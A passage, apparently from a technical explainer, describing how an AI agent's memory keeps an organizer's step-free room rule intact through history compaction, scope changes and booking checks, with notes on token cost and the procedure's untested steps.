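| 5 | The organizer states the rule | The software adds it for all rooms, until the conference ends |
| About 150 | The agent compacts its history | The entry returns unchanged |
| 210 | The caterer raises the price to $46 | None, because the price is a fact and belongs in ordinary memory |
| 250 | The organizer allows an upstairs speakers' lounge | The scope becomes all rooms except the lounge |
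| About 277 | The agent compacts again | The entry returns with its new scope |
| 330 | The agent tries to book an upstairs room for a session | The check blocks the booking, and the agent looks for another room |

If no step-free room is large enough, the agent should tell the organizer instead of quietly dropping the rule.

Twenty rules as long as Chen's would add about 940 tokens to each prompt. With hundreds of rules, the software would have to choose which ones to show, and it could miss one the way a similarity search does. The organizer can also read a short list and notice if the step-free rule is missing, which is much harder with a long summary and impossible with an encrypted one.

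Nobody appears to have tested this whole procedure. Deciding how a new message affects an old rule is probably its least reliable step, because a user may imply a change without stating it, as in STALE. For example, the organizer might write at step 300 that the venue has installed an elevator. The rule would still apply, but more rooms would now satisfy it. The software should therefore leave the entry unchanged and update the facts it uses to check each room.
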